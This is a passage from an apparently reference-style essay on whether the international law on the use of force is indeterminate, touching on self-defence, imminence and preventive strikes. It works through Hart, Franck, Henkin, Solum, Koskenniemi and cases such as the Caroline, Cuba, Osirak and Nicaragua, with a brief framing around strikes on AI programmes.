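# Can International Law Justify Almost Any Use of Force? The Indeterminacy Critiques and Preventive Strikes on AI

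## The Charter rules on force and three claims about indeterminacy

The law on the use of force, or *jus ad bellum*, governs when one state may use armed force against another. A separate body of rules, *jus in bello*, governs how both sides must fight once a war has begun, whoever started it. The modern *jus ad bellum* dates from 1945 and rests on a few articles of the United Nations Charter, a treaty that binds nearly every state, and on customary law, some of which is older. Since the 1960s, critics in law and political science have argued that these rules are so open, or so easy for governments to use for their own purposes, that a competent lawyer can justify almost any attack. If they are right, the law may offer little protection against new kinds of attack, such as a strike on another state's artificial intelligence programme to prevent it from developing a capability.

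### The ban and its exceptions

Article 2(4) bars every UN member from the "threat or use of force" against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. This was a large change. In *The permissive power of the ban on war*, the political scientist Hurd (2016) lists unpaid debts, dynastic quarrels and border incursions among the harms that sovereigns once cited to justify war.

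The Charter has two exceptions to the ban. The first is authorisation by the Security Council, a body of fifteen states that can order military action under Article 42 once it has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Such a decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The second is self-defence. Article 51 preserves a state's "inherent right" to defend itself, or to help defend another state, "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace.

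When a government invites foreign troops to fight rebels on its territory, the troops are not using force against that state, so lawyers commonly treat the operation as outside the ban altogether. Disputes about consent tend to concern who can speak for the state and whether the invitation was genuine.

"Armed attack" is a narrower term than "use of force". Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, a legal analysis of the 2026 war against Iran, summarises a 1986 ruling on this point by the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States. The court held that a state commits an armed attack if it sends armed bands across a border and their violence is grave enough, but not if it only arms and equips such a group. A state can therefore be wronged by another, even by force, without gaining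 a right to respond with force.

### Necessity, proportionality and imminence

Article 51 doesn't say how much force a defender may use, or whether it must try something else first. Those rules come from custom, which consists of what states generally do and their belief that the law requires or permits it (*opinio juris*). Defensive force must be necessary, meaning that no other adequate means is available, and proportionate, meaning no greater than the defence needs. Hardly anyone disputes these two conditions. Many states add that force used before an attack is lawful only if the attack is imminent.

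Lawyers usually trace these conditions to a night raid on the Niagara River. In 1837 Britain faced a rebellion in Canada, and an American steamer, the *Caroline*, was carrying men and munitions to rebels on Navy Island, on the British side. On 29 December a British-Canadian force crossed to the American bank, where the ship was docked, set it on fire and sent it over the falls. At least one American died. Britain pleaded self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, answered in 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the raiders had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive".

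Webster sent the same passage to the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, in July 1842. Green finds in *Docking the Caroline* that Ashburton accepted Webster's statement of the law, repeated its wording more than once, and still maintained that the raid satisfied it. The two governments agreed on the rule but disagreed about the facts. According to *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter on the dispute, people at the time divided mostly along national lines, and some scholars still doubt that the raid was lawful.

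Webster's formula is stricter than the law today. Green compared it with what states have done and claimed since 1945 and found necessity and proportionality firmly established, but in a milder form. A state's survival need not be at stake. Most governments accepted Britain's military response to the Argentine occupation of the Falkland Islands in 1982, although the occupation did not threaten the United Kingdom's existence. On Green's reading, a state also need not exhaust every peaceful means, but it must show either that it tried them or that nobody could reasonably have expected it to. When Seychelles forces drove off mercenaries directed by South Africa in 1981, every member of the Security Council commended them, and nobody asked whether they had tried to negotiate. South Africa's raids on its neighbours in 1986 drew condemnation partly because Commonwealth mediators were at work at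 the time.

Proportionality is vaguer still, because lawyers disagree about what the response must be in proportion to. Some compare it to the scale of the attack, and others to the effort needed to stop the attack, which can be large even when the attack is small.

Imminence causes the most difficulty because it concerns force used before anyone has attacked. Some lawyers read "if an armed attack occurs" literally, so that a state must wait until an attack has landed, or at least been launched. Others emphasize the word "inherent" and argue that the drafters preserved the older customary right, described in Webster's letter, to act against an attack that is about to happen. The United States and several other states take this wider view.

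Anticipatory self-defence is force used before an armed attack has occurred, against an attack said to be imminent. For example, a state acts in anticipation if it intercepts an enemy order to bomb its ports at dawn and destroys the bombers before they take off. Preventive self-defence is force used against a danger that is not yet imminent, such as a rival's growing capability. The standard example is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, when Iraq had no nuclear weapon and nobody had shown that it was planning an attack.

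The line between anticipatory and preventive force depends on what "imminent" means. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, distinguishes a temporal sense, in which the attack is on its way, from a contextual sense, in which the defender faces its last window of opportunity to avert the attack. Under the contextual sense, the attack could in principle be well in the future, so some force that lawyers would otherwise call preventive becomes anticipatory.

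Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He argues that Webster's test was always about necessity, with imminence as only one factor. On this account, a state may use force if three conditions are met: its adversary has threatened or committed an armed attack or something tantamount to one, the alternatives have failed or are impracticable, and competent intelligence indicates that national security requires force now. A rival's build-up of an enormously destructive arsenal may by itself begin to meet the first condition if the rival has the intent and capability to use it. Oakley concludes that preventive self-defence has real legal weight.

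The Just Security analysis, however, finds that the weight of both state and expert opinion is against a right of preventive self-defence, and adds that the US government has never adopted the theory. Oakley's test also has a practical weakness, because much of the case for a strike would rest on an intelligence forecast, which outsiders mostly cannot observe, rather than on visible preparations for an attack. Oakley does ask governments to publish the factual record for each condition, which would help outsiders judge a strike afterwards but would not help the target.

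### Who decides

No state needs permission to defend itself. A government that believes it is under attack, or about to be, decides for itself whether the conditions for self-defense are met, and any review comes after it has acted. Article 51 requires the government to report its measures "immediately" to the Security Council. The reporting duty, as written, requires nothing more, but D'Alessandra interprets it as including a compelling legal justification, with the burden on the state that used force.

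The Council can then respond, though its voting rules protect the permanent members. A party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the Charter, but not from votes under Chapter VII, which covers threats to the peace and enforcement. A permanent member can therefore veto a Chapter VII decision against its own war.

Courts seldom fill the gap. Every UN member is automatically a party to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, but the Court can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. It could decide Iran's case against the United States over attacks on Iranian oil platforms, as it did in 2003, because a clause in a 1955 treaty gave it jurisdiction. Green cites five of the Court's rulings on self-defence between 1986 and 2005 to show how it treats necessity and proportionality. Two were non-binding advisory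 opinions. The list is not meant to be complete, but it is short compared with the number of times states used force in those two decades.

Hurd concludes from this arrangement that if a state's own security interests settle whether its war counts as self-defence, the ban on war is "law that cannot be broken". That conclusion does not follow just from states judging their own case first, because other governments judge it afterwards and may disagree.

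### Three claims inside one slogan

The complaint that "international law can justify anything" combines three claims, which this reference gives its own labels. The *availability claim* is that a lawyer can find a recognisable legal argument for almost any use of force. The *parity claim* is that the opposing arguments are also equally good in law, so that someone who knew all the law and all the facts would have no legal reason to prefer either side. The *no-effect claim* is that legal argument does not change what states do.

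Evidence for one of these claims need not support another. Many government letters claiming self-defence, for example, support only the availability claim. The parity claim depends on how well the arguments in those letters withstand criticism, and the no-effect claim depends on what the governments would have done if they had been unable to write them. Critics also differ in which claim they need. H. L. A. Hart's idea of open texture, that every general rule has a clear core and uncertain edges, supports at most a modest version of the availability claim. The Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi comes closer to the parity claim, and scholars who apply game theory to international law argue for the no-effect claim.

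Osirak shows how availability can hold without parity. Israel argued that a hostile state with a reactor might one day build a bomb, and that self-defence would be worth little if it had to wait for that day. Any international lawyer would recognise this as a legal argument, so availability holds. Yet the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The United States, which voted for the resolution, explained that there was no evidence of an Iraqi attack, launched or planned, and that the mere capacity to injure another state was not a sufficient basis for defensive force. The unanimous vote does not prove much about legal merit, because governments may vote from interest. The US explanation is better evidence against parity, because it identifies a requirement of the rule, an attack under way or in preparation, that Israel's case did not meet.

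The episode may also count against the no-effect claim. The United States was Israel's ally and could have vetoed the resolution. If the weakness of the legal case was even part of the reason it did not, then legal argument changed what a state did, although it failed to stop the raid. A sceptic can answer that Washington had political reasons, and the vote alone cannot settle that. But Israel could have made an argument that was bad, and the United States could have withheld its veto for that reason. Parity and the no-effect claim therefore need support beyond the fact that Israel was able to make an argument.

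How open the rules are is a further question, and an older quarrel about domestic law supplies a way to measure it. In the 1980s a number of American critical legal scholars argued that existing doctrine lets a judge justify any result in any case. Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, replied by comparing two sets. Let *I* be the set of all imaginable results of a case, however ridiculous, and *L* the set of results that a judge could square with the legal materials as a whole. Then the law is

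- determinate for that case if *L* contains exactly one result;
- indeterminate if *L* = *I*, so that the law excludes nothing;
- underdeterminate if *L* is only a part of *I*.

(Read strictly, the last definition covers determinate cases too. The useful sense is that more than one result survives but not all of them do.)

Solum illustrates this with the American rule that a president must be at least thirty-five. One critic had argued that the rule stands for a principle of maturity, so a court could admit a precocious thirty-four-year-old. Solum answered that even if this is so, a very immature eleven-year-old still could not take office. Similarly, in self-defence, a lawyer who stretches "imminent" to cover a last window of opportunity may bring a strike on a nearly finished weapons plant within the rule, but the stretched rule still excludes a war to collect a debt.

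Solum also denied that every argument a person can think of is a legal argument. Someone could argue that the first paragraph of his article slanders the novelist Gore Vidal, whom it never mentions, but no one in the profession would accept that argument. The availability claim therefore needs the word "recognisable", because without it the claim is trivially true.

Defenders of the indeterminacy thesis can fairly reply that excluding absurd results matters little if both realistic ones remain, because something other than law then decides the case. Solum's own account of a "hard" case allows for this, since the acceptable results include a win for either side even though the law rules out many other results. In the law on force, the question is often just whether an attack was lawful. That question has only two possible answers, so a law that leaves both open is indeterminate by Solum's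 definition too. The same rules may therefore be underdeterminate about force in general, since they exclude many wars, and indeterminate about a particular strike. From here on, indeterminacy means that the law does not settle which of two opposed conclusions is right, and underdetermination means that it rules out some conclusions but leaves more than one open.

Solum's test is harder to apply to international law than to domestic law. Solum had in mind judges, and a legal profession that broadly agrees on which arguments a judge may accept. No judge ever rules on most uses of force. Instead, foreign ministries, their legal advisers and academic lawyers in nearly two hundred states decide what belongs in *L*, so its size depends partly on whose rejection of an argument counts.

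## Open texture and early disputes over the ban on force, 1961 to 1986

The modest version of the availability claim comes from *The Concept of Law* (1961), a book about law in general by the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Its seventh chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, explains why any rule written in general words will leave some cases unsettled. Hart was also answering sceptics who held that rules do not bind courts at all, so he also showed the limits of this uncertainty.

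### Hart's core and edge

Hart's example is a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a bicycle, an aeroplane or a pair of roller skates shares only some of a car's features, and the park-keeper cannot tell from the word alone which features matter. Rules of interpretation can reduce the doubt but never end it, because they too use general words that need interpreting. The decision-maker must ask whether the new case resembles the plain one "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects. Hart says the answer may be reasonable but is in effect a choice.

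More careful drafting would not fix this, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not fully decided what they want either. People who ban vehicles from a park have decided that quiet matters more than letting cars in, but not whether it matters more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because nobody thought of one. When the toy car turns up, they settle their aim and the meaning of "vehicle" together.

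Most cases are clearer than the toy car. Hart argues that general words would be useless without familiar cases in which people agree on how to apply them. He also thinks uncertainty varies with the subject. Where one feature of an act nearly always outweighs everything else, as with killing, lawmakers can write a firm rule with a few exceptions. Where the circumstances matter too much for that, they use a variable standard such as "due care", and people may learn what it required only afterwards, from a court. In the law on force, the ban in Article 2(4) resembles the rule against killing, with self-defence as an exception, while necessity and proportionality resemble due care.

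Nobody can list all the exceptions to a rule in advance, and the sceptics Hart had in mind concluded from this that there was no rule. Hart replies, "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." In his example, someone who breaks a promise to visit a friend in order to look after a person who is dangerously ill has not shown that promises never bind.

The Harvard lawyer Lon Fuller challenged the core of seemingly clear cases rather than the borderline ones. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's example of a war memorial made from a truck in perfect working order. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, yet Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. Similarly, a state that invades its neighbour to stop a massacre has plainly used force, but its lawyers can argue that the purpose of the ban does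 not extend to such a case. Fuller's objection makes more cases uncertain than Hart allowed, but it still leaves a core of clear ones, because in most invasions the ordinary meaning of the words and the purpose of the rule lead to the same answer.

Hart had doubts about international law as a whole. His opening chapter, *Persistent Questions*, lists it with primitive law as a leading case where even lawyers hesitate to use the word "law". He gives his reasons in a passage that *What Makes a Social Order Primitive?* quotes and defends. International law has no legislature, no courts with compulsory jurisdiction and no central system of sanctions. It therefore resembles a simple society with rules of conduct but no "secondary" rules for changing them or judging disputes. Arguably it also lacks a "rule of recognition", an agreed test of which rules are valid. Hart still thought international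 rules could bind, because states accept them and use them to press claims and admit faults. *International Law*, an essay that looks back on Hart's chapter after fifty years, praises what he wrote on sovereignty and sanctions but finds "obtuseness" in his treatment of secondary rules.

Even if Hart was too hard on international law, its shortage of courts matters for open texture. In a national system, a judge decides a doubtful case, and the precedent makes later cases like it fairly plain. Among states, the same doubt can go unresolved for decades.

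"Armed attack" also has a core of clear cases, such as Iraq's occupation of Kuwait in 1990. The United States faced an edge case in October 1962, when Cuba let the Soviet Union install nuclear missiles within range of American cities. Nobody had fired anything and Cuba had consented, but the missiles could have done far more damage than an ordinary invasion, with almost no warning.

### The Cuban quarantine

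On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced a "quarantine" of Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. The US Navy would stop ships, including ships from third countries, and search them for offensive weapons. Colman (2019), in *Towards ‘world support’ and ‘the ultimate judgment of history’*, reconstructs the legal case for the quarantine from American and British archives.

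In September, before the United States knew of the missiles, the State Department's Legal Adviser, Abram Chayes, had already considered a blockade and doubted that it would be legal. The United States was not at war with Cuba, so it could not impose a wartime blockade, and a "pacific" blockade had to be proportionate to a specific wrong by Cuba. The Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body, could support a blockade by a two-thirds vote, but Article 53 of the Charter requires the Security Council to authorise enforcement action by regional bodies, and the Soviet Union would veto that. At about the same time, Norbert Schlei of the Justice Department concluded that the United States could use force to end a nuclear threat from Cuba, which was in substance an argument from self-defence. Colman remarks that the government therefore had a legal case "off-the-peg" when the missiles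 appeared.

The United States adopted Chayes's regional theory without his reservations. Its lawyers argued first that the quarantine of Cuba was not a blockade, because it turned back only military cargo. They then argued that the OAS could approve it without the Security Council. The Rio Treaty of 1947 allowed the American states to respond, with armed force if they chose, to "an aggression that is not an armed attack", so the lawyers did not have to show that the missiles were an armed attack. Article 53 of the UN Charter requires the Council to authorize any regional "enforcement action", but Chayes maintained that the quarantine fell short of that.

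Chayes wrote in his 1974 book on the crisis that the government had left out Article 51 because a plea of self-defence would have implied that national discretion, rather than international law, governed the situation. If missiles that an ally accepts on its own soil count as an armed attack, every state may decide for itself which deployments it will tolerate. The United States had its own missiles in Turkey, Italy and Britain, and a State Department planner privately called the distinction between these and the Cuban missiles "a plain, subjective rationalisation". Australian officials feared that if the Cuban bases were aggression, American weapons in Australia might one day justify a Soviet quarantine of their country. Britain's Lord Chancellor, Lord Dilhorne, observed that the Americans seemed to be acting to stop the threat from becoming imminent, which would make the measure preventive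 rather than anticipatory.

The government did not keep to this line everywhere. *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* (1970), by the American lawyer Thomas Franck, points out that Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the UN, described the blockade as "anticipatory" self-defence. Myres McDougal of Yale defended it on that ground in *The Soviet-Cuban Quarantine and Self-Defense* (1963), against Quincy Wright, one of the few American scholars who thought it unlawful. Opinion tended to follow nationality, much as it had in the *Caroline* affair. Most American jurists who published a view sided with the government, while British government lawyers mostly did not accept its case.

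A sceptic can say that the law served only to justify a decision Kennedy had already made. He announced the quarantine the day before the OAS voted, and he told congressional leaders that if the OAS refused he would go ahead with an "illegal" blockade. Chayes set aside the doubts he had held in September. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, who had asked Washington for its best legal case, told his Canadian counterpart that legal criticisms were "sterile and irrelevant". Colman judges that the Soviet Union had the stronger legal position but still had to retreat, because it was militarily weak in the Caribbean and feared escalation. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, concluded in 1963 that the propriety of the quarantine was not a legal issue, because law does not deal with questions of ultimate power.

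Chayes claimed less for law than this reading supposes. He held that it counted against an air strike or an invasion, supplied a public justification and, through the OAS, offered a procedure for gaining support, but did not dictate the decision. In an interview summarised by Digital Commonwealth, he recalled running to the White House with the signed OAS resolution and seeing Kennedy drop everything to sign the quarantine proclamation. Just Security's *International Law Was Key to Solving the Cold War's Greatest Crisis* goes further, arguing that Kennedy's advisers sought the OAS vote largely because they believed the law required it.

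Hart distinguishes people who accept a rule from those who only pretend to. Someone who is pretending picks a suitable rule after making the decision, and nothing else they say or do suggests that they regard it as binding. By that test, the evidence about Cuba is mixed. The government waited for the vote before it signed the order, let civilian goods through, and dropped an argument that it would not have wanted to hear from Moscow. But Kennedy was willing to act without the vote. The law probably affected the form of the blockade, and perhaps the choice of a blockade over an air strike. It is much less likely that a legal objection would have led Kennedy to leave the missiles alone.

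### Franck's obituary and Henkin's reply

In November 1962 Harlan Cleveland, who ran the State Department's office for international organisations, warned that the Soviet Union could use the regional theory to send its own alliance, the Warsaw Pact, against a member "striving for freedom". In August 1968 Warsaw Pact troops occupied Czechoslovakia. The Soviet ambassador told the Security Council that the matter concerned only the Czechoslovaks and their fellow socialist states.

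Franck built much of his 1970 article on such parallels. He thought three developments had destroyed the ban on force. States increasingly fought through insurgents, so outsiders could not easily tell who had attacked whom. Nuclear weapons made it dangerous to wait to be attacked. Regional organisations had let each superpower police its own bloc.

Franck drew his evidence from particular conflicts. In 1958 Lebanon complained to the Security Council that men and arms were coming in from the United Arab Republic, the union of Egypt and Syria. UN observers did not confirm infiltration on the scale that Lebanon alleged, but American marines landed anyway. In Vietnam, the United States claimed to be acting in collective self-defence of the South, while both sides obstructed the commission meant to supervise the 1954 ceasefire. President Johnson defended the American intervention in the Dominican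 Republic in 1965 as a way to help prevent "another Communist state in this hemisphere". *Pravda* later defended the occupation of Czechoslovakia in similar terms, arguing that a weakened link in the socialist system affected every socialist country. Franck concluded that Article 2(4) had little control over what states did, and that national interest, especially that of the superpowers, had usually prevailed.

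Open texture explains only some of these disputes. Whether men and rifles were crossing the Lebanese border was a question of fact that even a perfect definition of "armed attack" would not have answered.

Louis Henkin, a lawyer at Columbia University, replied in 1971 in *The Reports of the Death of Article 2(4) Are Greatly Exaggerated*. He accepted that the rule was in grave condition but objected that Franck judged it only by its failures. The drafters wanted a standard of conduct that would deter violations, and Henkin thought they had succeeded to a real extent. He pointed out that traditional wars between states had become rarer, that most governments no longer planned their foreign policy around the expectation of attack, and that even a state that used force unlawfully tended to limit its aims, its weapons and the length of the fighting. He admitted that deterrence is hard to measure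 and that nuclear weapons and other changes had also made war less likely.

Franck's cases show that powerful states broke or bent the ban on force, but they cannot establish that the ban had no effect, because they leave out any wars it may have prevented. Henkin's argument depends on such wars, but he could not identify them.

With fifty more years of evidence, Ginsburg (2022) argues in *Article 2(4) and Authoritarian International Law* that Franck declared the ban dead too soon. He finds that governments have quite routinely rejected attempts by one state to absorb another, as they did over Kuwait. The exceptions, such as Western Sahara and Northern Cyprus, typically involved states whose status was new or disputed. The record is less clear for force used to change a government. The ban looks more like a rule with Hart's firm core and doubtful edge than like a dead rule.

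In *What Remains of Law Against War*, O'Connell (2025) concedes that the law against war appears to be dead, and that enough serious breaches can make a rule disappear under a positivist theory, which derives law from what states do and accept. O'Connell avoids that result by treating the ban as natural law, which does not depend on practice. No evidence could then refute the rule, whereas a run of successful conquests would have refuted Henkin's defence of it.

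### Osirak

In 1981 Israel made the self-defence argument that Chayes had avoided in 1962. Its aircraft bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad on 7 June, and five days later its ambassador, Yehuda Blum, told the Security Council that Israel had exercised its inherent right of self-defence, as preserved in Article 51. He argued that the right was old but its scope had widened as weapons grew more destructive, above all in the nuclear age. He also said that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948, and that Israel had pressed Iraq's suppliers, France and Italy, to stop, without success. Time was short, he said, because once the reactor was running, a strike could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

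The last point is an early version of the window-of-opportunity reading of imminence. Blum needed other governments to treat a closing window as equivalent to an approaching attack.

They refused, and on 19 June the Council adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the raid and called on Israel not to repeat it. The resolution also recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and said Iraq was entitled to redress. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspection, and the Council described the attack as a serious threat to the whole inspection system. It asked Israel, which had not joined the treaty, to open its nuclear facilities to inspectors, but imposed no sanctions.

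The vote was unanimous, but explanations of the violation differed. In the US explanation that Just Security quotes, the reason was that there had been no attack, and capacity alone was not enough. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the US ambassador, told the Council more narrowly that the United States found a violation solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The difference matters for later cases because Kirkpatrick's reasoning might allow a state to use force once it had exhausted those means, while under the first explanation failed diplomacy would not make capacity a sufficient reason.

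Every member of the Security Council agreed that the law prohibited the strike on Osirak, but governments disagreed about when else it prohibited preventive force. In Solum's terms, the law on preventive force in general was underdeterminate.

### The Nicaragua judgment

Neither Cuba nor Osirak led to a judgment. The International Court of Justice first fully tested a self-defence plea after Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984. The United States had armed and trained the Contras, rebels who were fighting the Nicaraguan government, and had mined Nicaragua's harbours. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose own rebels received weapons through Nicaragua. The United States withdrew after the Court ruled that it had jurisdiction, and in June 1986 the judges rejected the self-defence plea by twelve votes to three.

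Much of the ruling concerned a borderline case of "armed attack". The judges distinguished sending armed bands from merely arming them, which was a choice in Hart's sense, and the dissenting American judge, Stephen Schwebel, would have chosen differently. The Court also found that the American action against Nicaragua was not necessary, because the United States had begun its main operations months after El Salvador's army repelled the rebels' major offensive of January 1981, and the chief danger had passed without that action.

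In making this finding, the Court treated necessity as something a government could get wrong. Hurd, by contrast, infers that governments can never be wrong about self-defence because they make the first decision about it. In the same judgment, the Court also interpreted a commercial treaty that let each party take measures "necessary" to protect its essential security interests, and held that the party was not the sole judge of what was necessary.

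Hart had compared such situations to a game. Players without an official scorer can still keep score by applying the scoring rule, and each player's claim about the score can be mistaken. If the score were whatever a player announced, they would be playing a different game. Most wars never come before a court that could act as scorer, but that does not make every plea of self-defence correct.

The Court also said that a state that breaks a customary rule, but defends itself by appealing to an exception the rule already contains, confirms the rule even if the defence fails on the facts. Under paragraph 207, custom may begin to change if a state relies on "a novel right or an unprecedented exception" and other states share that view in principle. The Court was discussing the rule against intervention in other states' affairs. The United States had not claimed a new legal right to intervene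 for political reasons, and the Court classed its statements about such intervention as policy. *Has the U.S. Operation Against Maduro Changed the Prohibition* (Alexianu 2026) applies paragraph 207 to the ban on force, and adds that a new exception would need extensive and virtually uniform practice, together with broad acceptance that it is law.

This gives Henkin's side a partial answer to Franck, because a long list of violations does not end a rule if the violators keep claiming to obey it. But a rule that every government praised and broke would also pass this test, so lawyers who rely on the test need separate evidence that the rule affects conduct. The aftermath of the case provided little such evidence, since the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply with the judgment.

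### How far open texture reaches

Hart concedes to the critics that some cases at the edge of a rule have no uniquely correct answer and that whoever decides them must choose. These cases may matter more than their number suggests, because a government that cares about its legal position has reason to present its actions as one of them. Cuba and the supply of arms to El Salvador's rebels were both cases at the edge.

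But the parity claim also covers core cases, and there the critics must show more than that a state had an argument available. In 1990 Iraq argued that a revolutionary government in Kuwait had invited Iraqi troops in, and intervention by invitation is a recognised category. No independent Kuwaiti government had issued such an invitation, and the Security Council unanimously rejected the annexation. People could see that the argument was bad without settling the outer limits of "armed attack" or "consent".

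Open texture therefore supports parity in some hard cases but gives no reason to expect it in easy ones. To show that even easy cases have two equally good legal sides, a critic needs an argument that doesn't depend on the vagueness of words. Critical Legal Thinking explains that Koskenniemi bases his argument on the structure of international legal argument instead.

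## Koskenniemi's argument that legal reasoning works against itself, 1989 to 1990

Martti Koskenniemi was a lawyer in Finland's foreign ministry in the 1980s. In the *Epilogue (2005)* to *From Apology to Utopia*, he recalled that legal argument there, especially in his United Nations work, was rigorously formal yet seemed politically open-ended, and that no academic work he knew captured both impressions. Koskenniemi (1989) tried to explain this in the original book. He argued that international lawyers rely on two kinds of reason that undermine each other, so a competent opponent can always raise a valid objection, and nobody can end a dispute by legal argument alone. He summarised the book in *The Politics of International Law*, a 1990 article in the first issue of the European Journal of International Law.

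If Koskenniemi is right, even a plain invasion has two legal sides, and only politics can choose between them.

### Two demands on law

Koskenniemi begins with a liberal idea he finds in Thomas Hobbes, that what one person calls justice another calls cruelty, and no reasoning can settle which of them is right. A ruler who claims to follow natural justice may therefore be presenting his own preferences as justice. If nobody has special knowledge of what is just, people are free and equal, and only public rules independent of anyone's preferences can legitimately constrain them. International lawyers extended this reasoning to states. The argument of the 1990 article then has five steps.

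1. Law must be concrete. It must rest on something that lawyers can observe, such as what states do, want or accept, because otherwise it would be somebody's theory of justice.
2. Law must be normative. It must bind a state whatever that state wants, even when the state objects, because otherwise it would only describe the state's policy.
3. The closer a rule stays to what states do and accept, the less a lawyer can use it to criticise them. An opponent can call it an apology for power.
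4. The further a rule departs from what states do and accept, the harder it is to prove that it exists. An opponent can call it a utopia.
5. A lawyer can answer the charge of apology only by making the rule more normative, and the charge of utopia only by making it more concrete. Each answer exposes the lawyer to the opposite charge.

The book calls an argument *ascending* if it builds law up from the consent, practice or interests of states, and *descending* if it derives states' duties from a norm that stands above them, such as justice, good faith or the needs of the international community.

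Koskenniemi uses the same dilemma to sort modern theories of international law. Followers of the rule approach, which he associates with Hans Kelsen and Hersch Lauterpacht, insist that law is independent of policy, and so lose touch with what states do. Myres McDougal, who took a policy approach, treated rules as trends in past decisions and asked whether they served social goals. But if law is whatever is effective, it cannot restrain the powerful. McDougal tried to avoid this problem by adding basic values that hold whether or not they are effective, and critics replied that such values easily become an apology for the policies of particular states. McDougal's defence of the quarantine of Cuba lends some support to this objection.

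That leaves sceptics, who think international law neither controls states nor has much practical use, and idealists, who assume it controls states and has practical use. Koskenniemi thinks scepticism leads to cynicism and idealism to contradiction. He sees no stable middle position either, because a moderate theory looks convincing only until somebody disputes it.

### The American sources

Critical Legal Thinking's *Martti Koskenniemi* (2017), a short guide to the book, traces much of the method to the American critical legal studies movement of the 1970s and 1980s. Members of the movement argued that the deep structure of the law makes liberal legal rules inconsistent, whatever their content. The guide singles out Roberto Unger's *Knowledge and Politics* (1975) and Duncan Kennedy's studies of private law. Both writers thought that society is the source of individuals' identity and also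 a threat to it.

David Kennedy of Harvard Law School applied this idea to states in a 1980 article and in *International Legal Structures* (1987). Meier reconstructs the reasoning in *Indeterminacy of International Law?* (2021). A norm binds a state either because the state consented to it or because something else, such as justice, overrides consent. Consent alone cannot explain why a state must keep an agreement it now regrets. The usual answer is that agreements must be kept. But if that principle binds only because states agreed to it, the answer is circular, and if it binds without agreement, the lawyer is no longer relying on consent.

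Kennedy illustrated the problem with the *Nuclear Tests* case of 1974, in which the International Court of Justice had to decide whether a public declaration by France legally bound it. He wrote out the arguments that Australia and France could have made, marking those based on consent as "hard" and the others as "soft". Australia begins with the hard argument that France is bound because it intended to be. France answers that only France can know its own intention. Australia switches to a soft argument and appeals to reasonable expectations. France accepts that standard but says nobody should have relied on a mere statement of policy. Australia replies that only Australia can interpret its own reliance, which is the same privilege France claimed in its first reply.

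Koskenniemi's ascending and descending arguments closely resemble Kennedy's hard and soft ones, and he credited Kennedy with whatever merit his book might have. In *Last Treatise*, Kennedy (2006) praised Koskenniemi for both synthesising the field and showing that no stable synthesis was possible. Koskenniemi's other sources included Ferdinand de Saussure's structural linguistics and Chaïm Perelman's theory of argumentation.

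### How each defence borrows from the other side

A dispute over Greenland shows this borrowing. In 1933 Norway and Denmark argued over the eastern part of the island before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. Norway first argued that it had occupied the territory and that the opinions of other states could not affect its rights. Denmark relied on other states' general recognition of its title. In Koskenniemi's account, each then adopted the other's opening position. Norway argued that a widely recognised rule gave title to an occupier, and Denmark argued that Norway could not have occupied land that Denmark already held. Both states now claimed both occupation and recognition, so the court could not decide the case by choosing between the two, and it found that Denmark had both and Norway had neither.

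Lawyers often try to meet both demands through tacit consent. On this theory, a state that did not protest against a rule has accepted it, even if it now objects. Koskenniemi replies that the lawyer is then claiming to know a state's will better than the state does. If the lawyer says instead that silence binds because other states were entitled to rely on it, the argument rests on fairness rather than consent.

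Customary law has a similar difficulty. Koskenniemi argues that courts cannot observe states' legal beliefs (*opinio juris*) separately, so they infer them from practice, yet they need those beliefs to tell which practice counts. For example, he says that in the *Nicaragua* judgment the International Court of Justice declared the ban on force to be custom without seriously trying to establish it from practice and belief. The criticism weakens the ban less than it may seem to, because nearly every state has also expressly accepted the ban by joining the UN.

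### The bombed laboratory

The 1990 article includes an imaginary dispute about air pollution between two states, A and B. The same method can be applied to force. Suppose A bombs a laboratory in B where scientists are developing a weapon that could kill much of A's population. A pleads self-defence, although the weapon is unfinished and B has neither attacked nor ordered an attack.

| Round | State A (attacker) | State B (target) |
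|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ascending: A joined the Charter on the understanding that it kept its inherent right of self-defence. It never agreed to wait for the first blow. | Descending: The ban on force protects every state and binds A whatever A intended. An attacker cannot write its own exception. |
| 2 | Ascending: A ban that no endangered government would obey is only a wish. States do strike first when they see no other way. | Ascending: The Security Council condemned the Osirak raid, and A raised no objection. B, for its part, never consented to bombs on its soil. |
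| 3 | Descending: Silence about one reactor is not consent. No just rule could require a population to wait for its own destruction. | Descending: Justice requires restraint. If suspicion were enough to justify bombing, no population would be safe, including A's. |
| 4 | Ascending: Appeals to justice can support anything, so look at what governments accept. Many accept force against an imminent attack, and a last chance to prevent an attack makes it imminent. | Ascending: Most governments have not accepted that reading, and B never did. A cannot bind B by redefining a word. |
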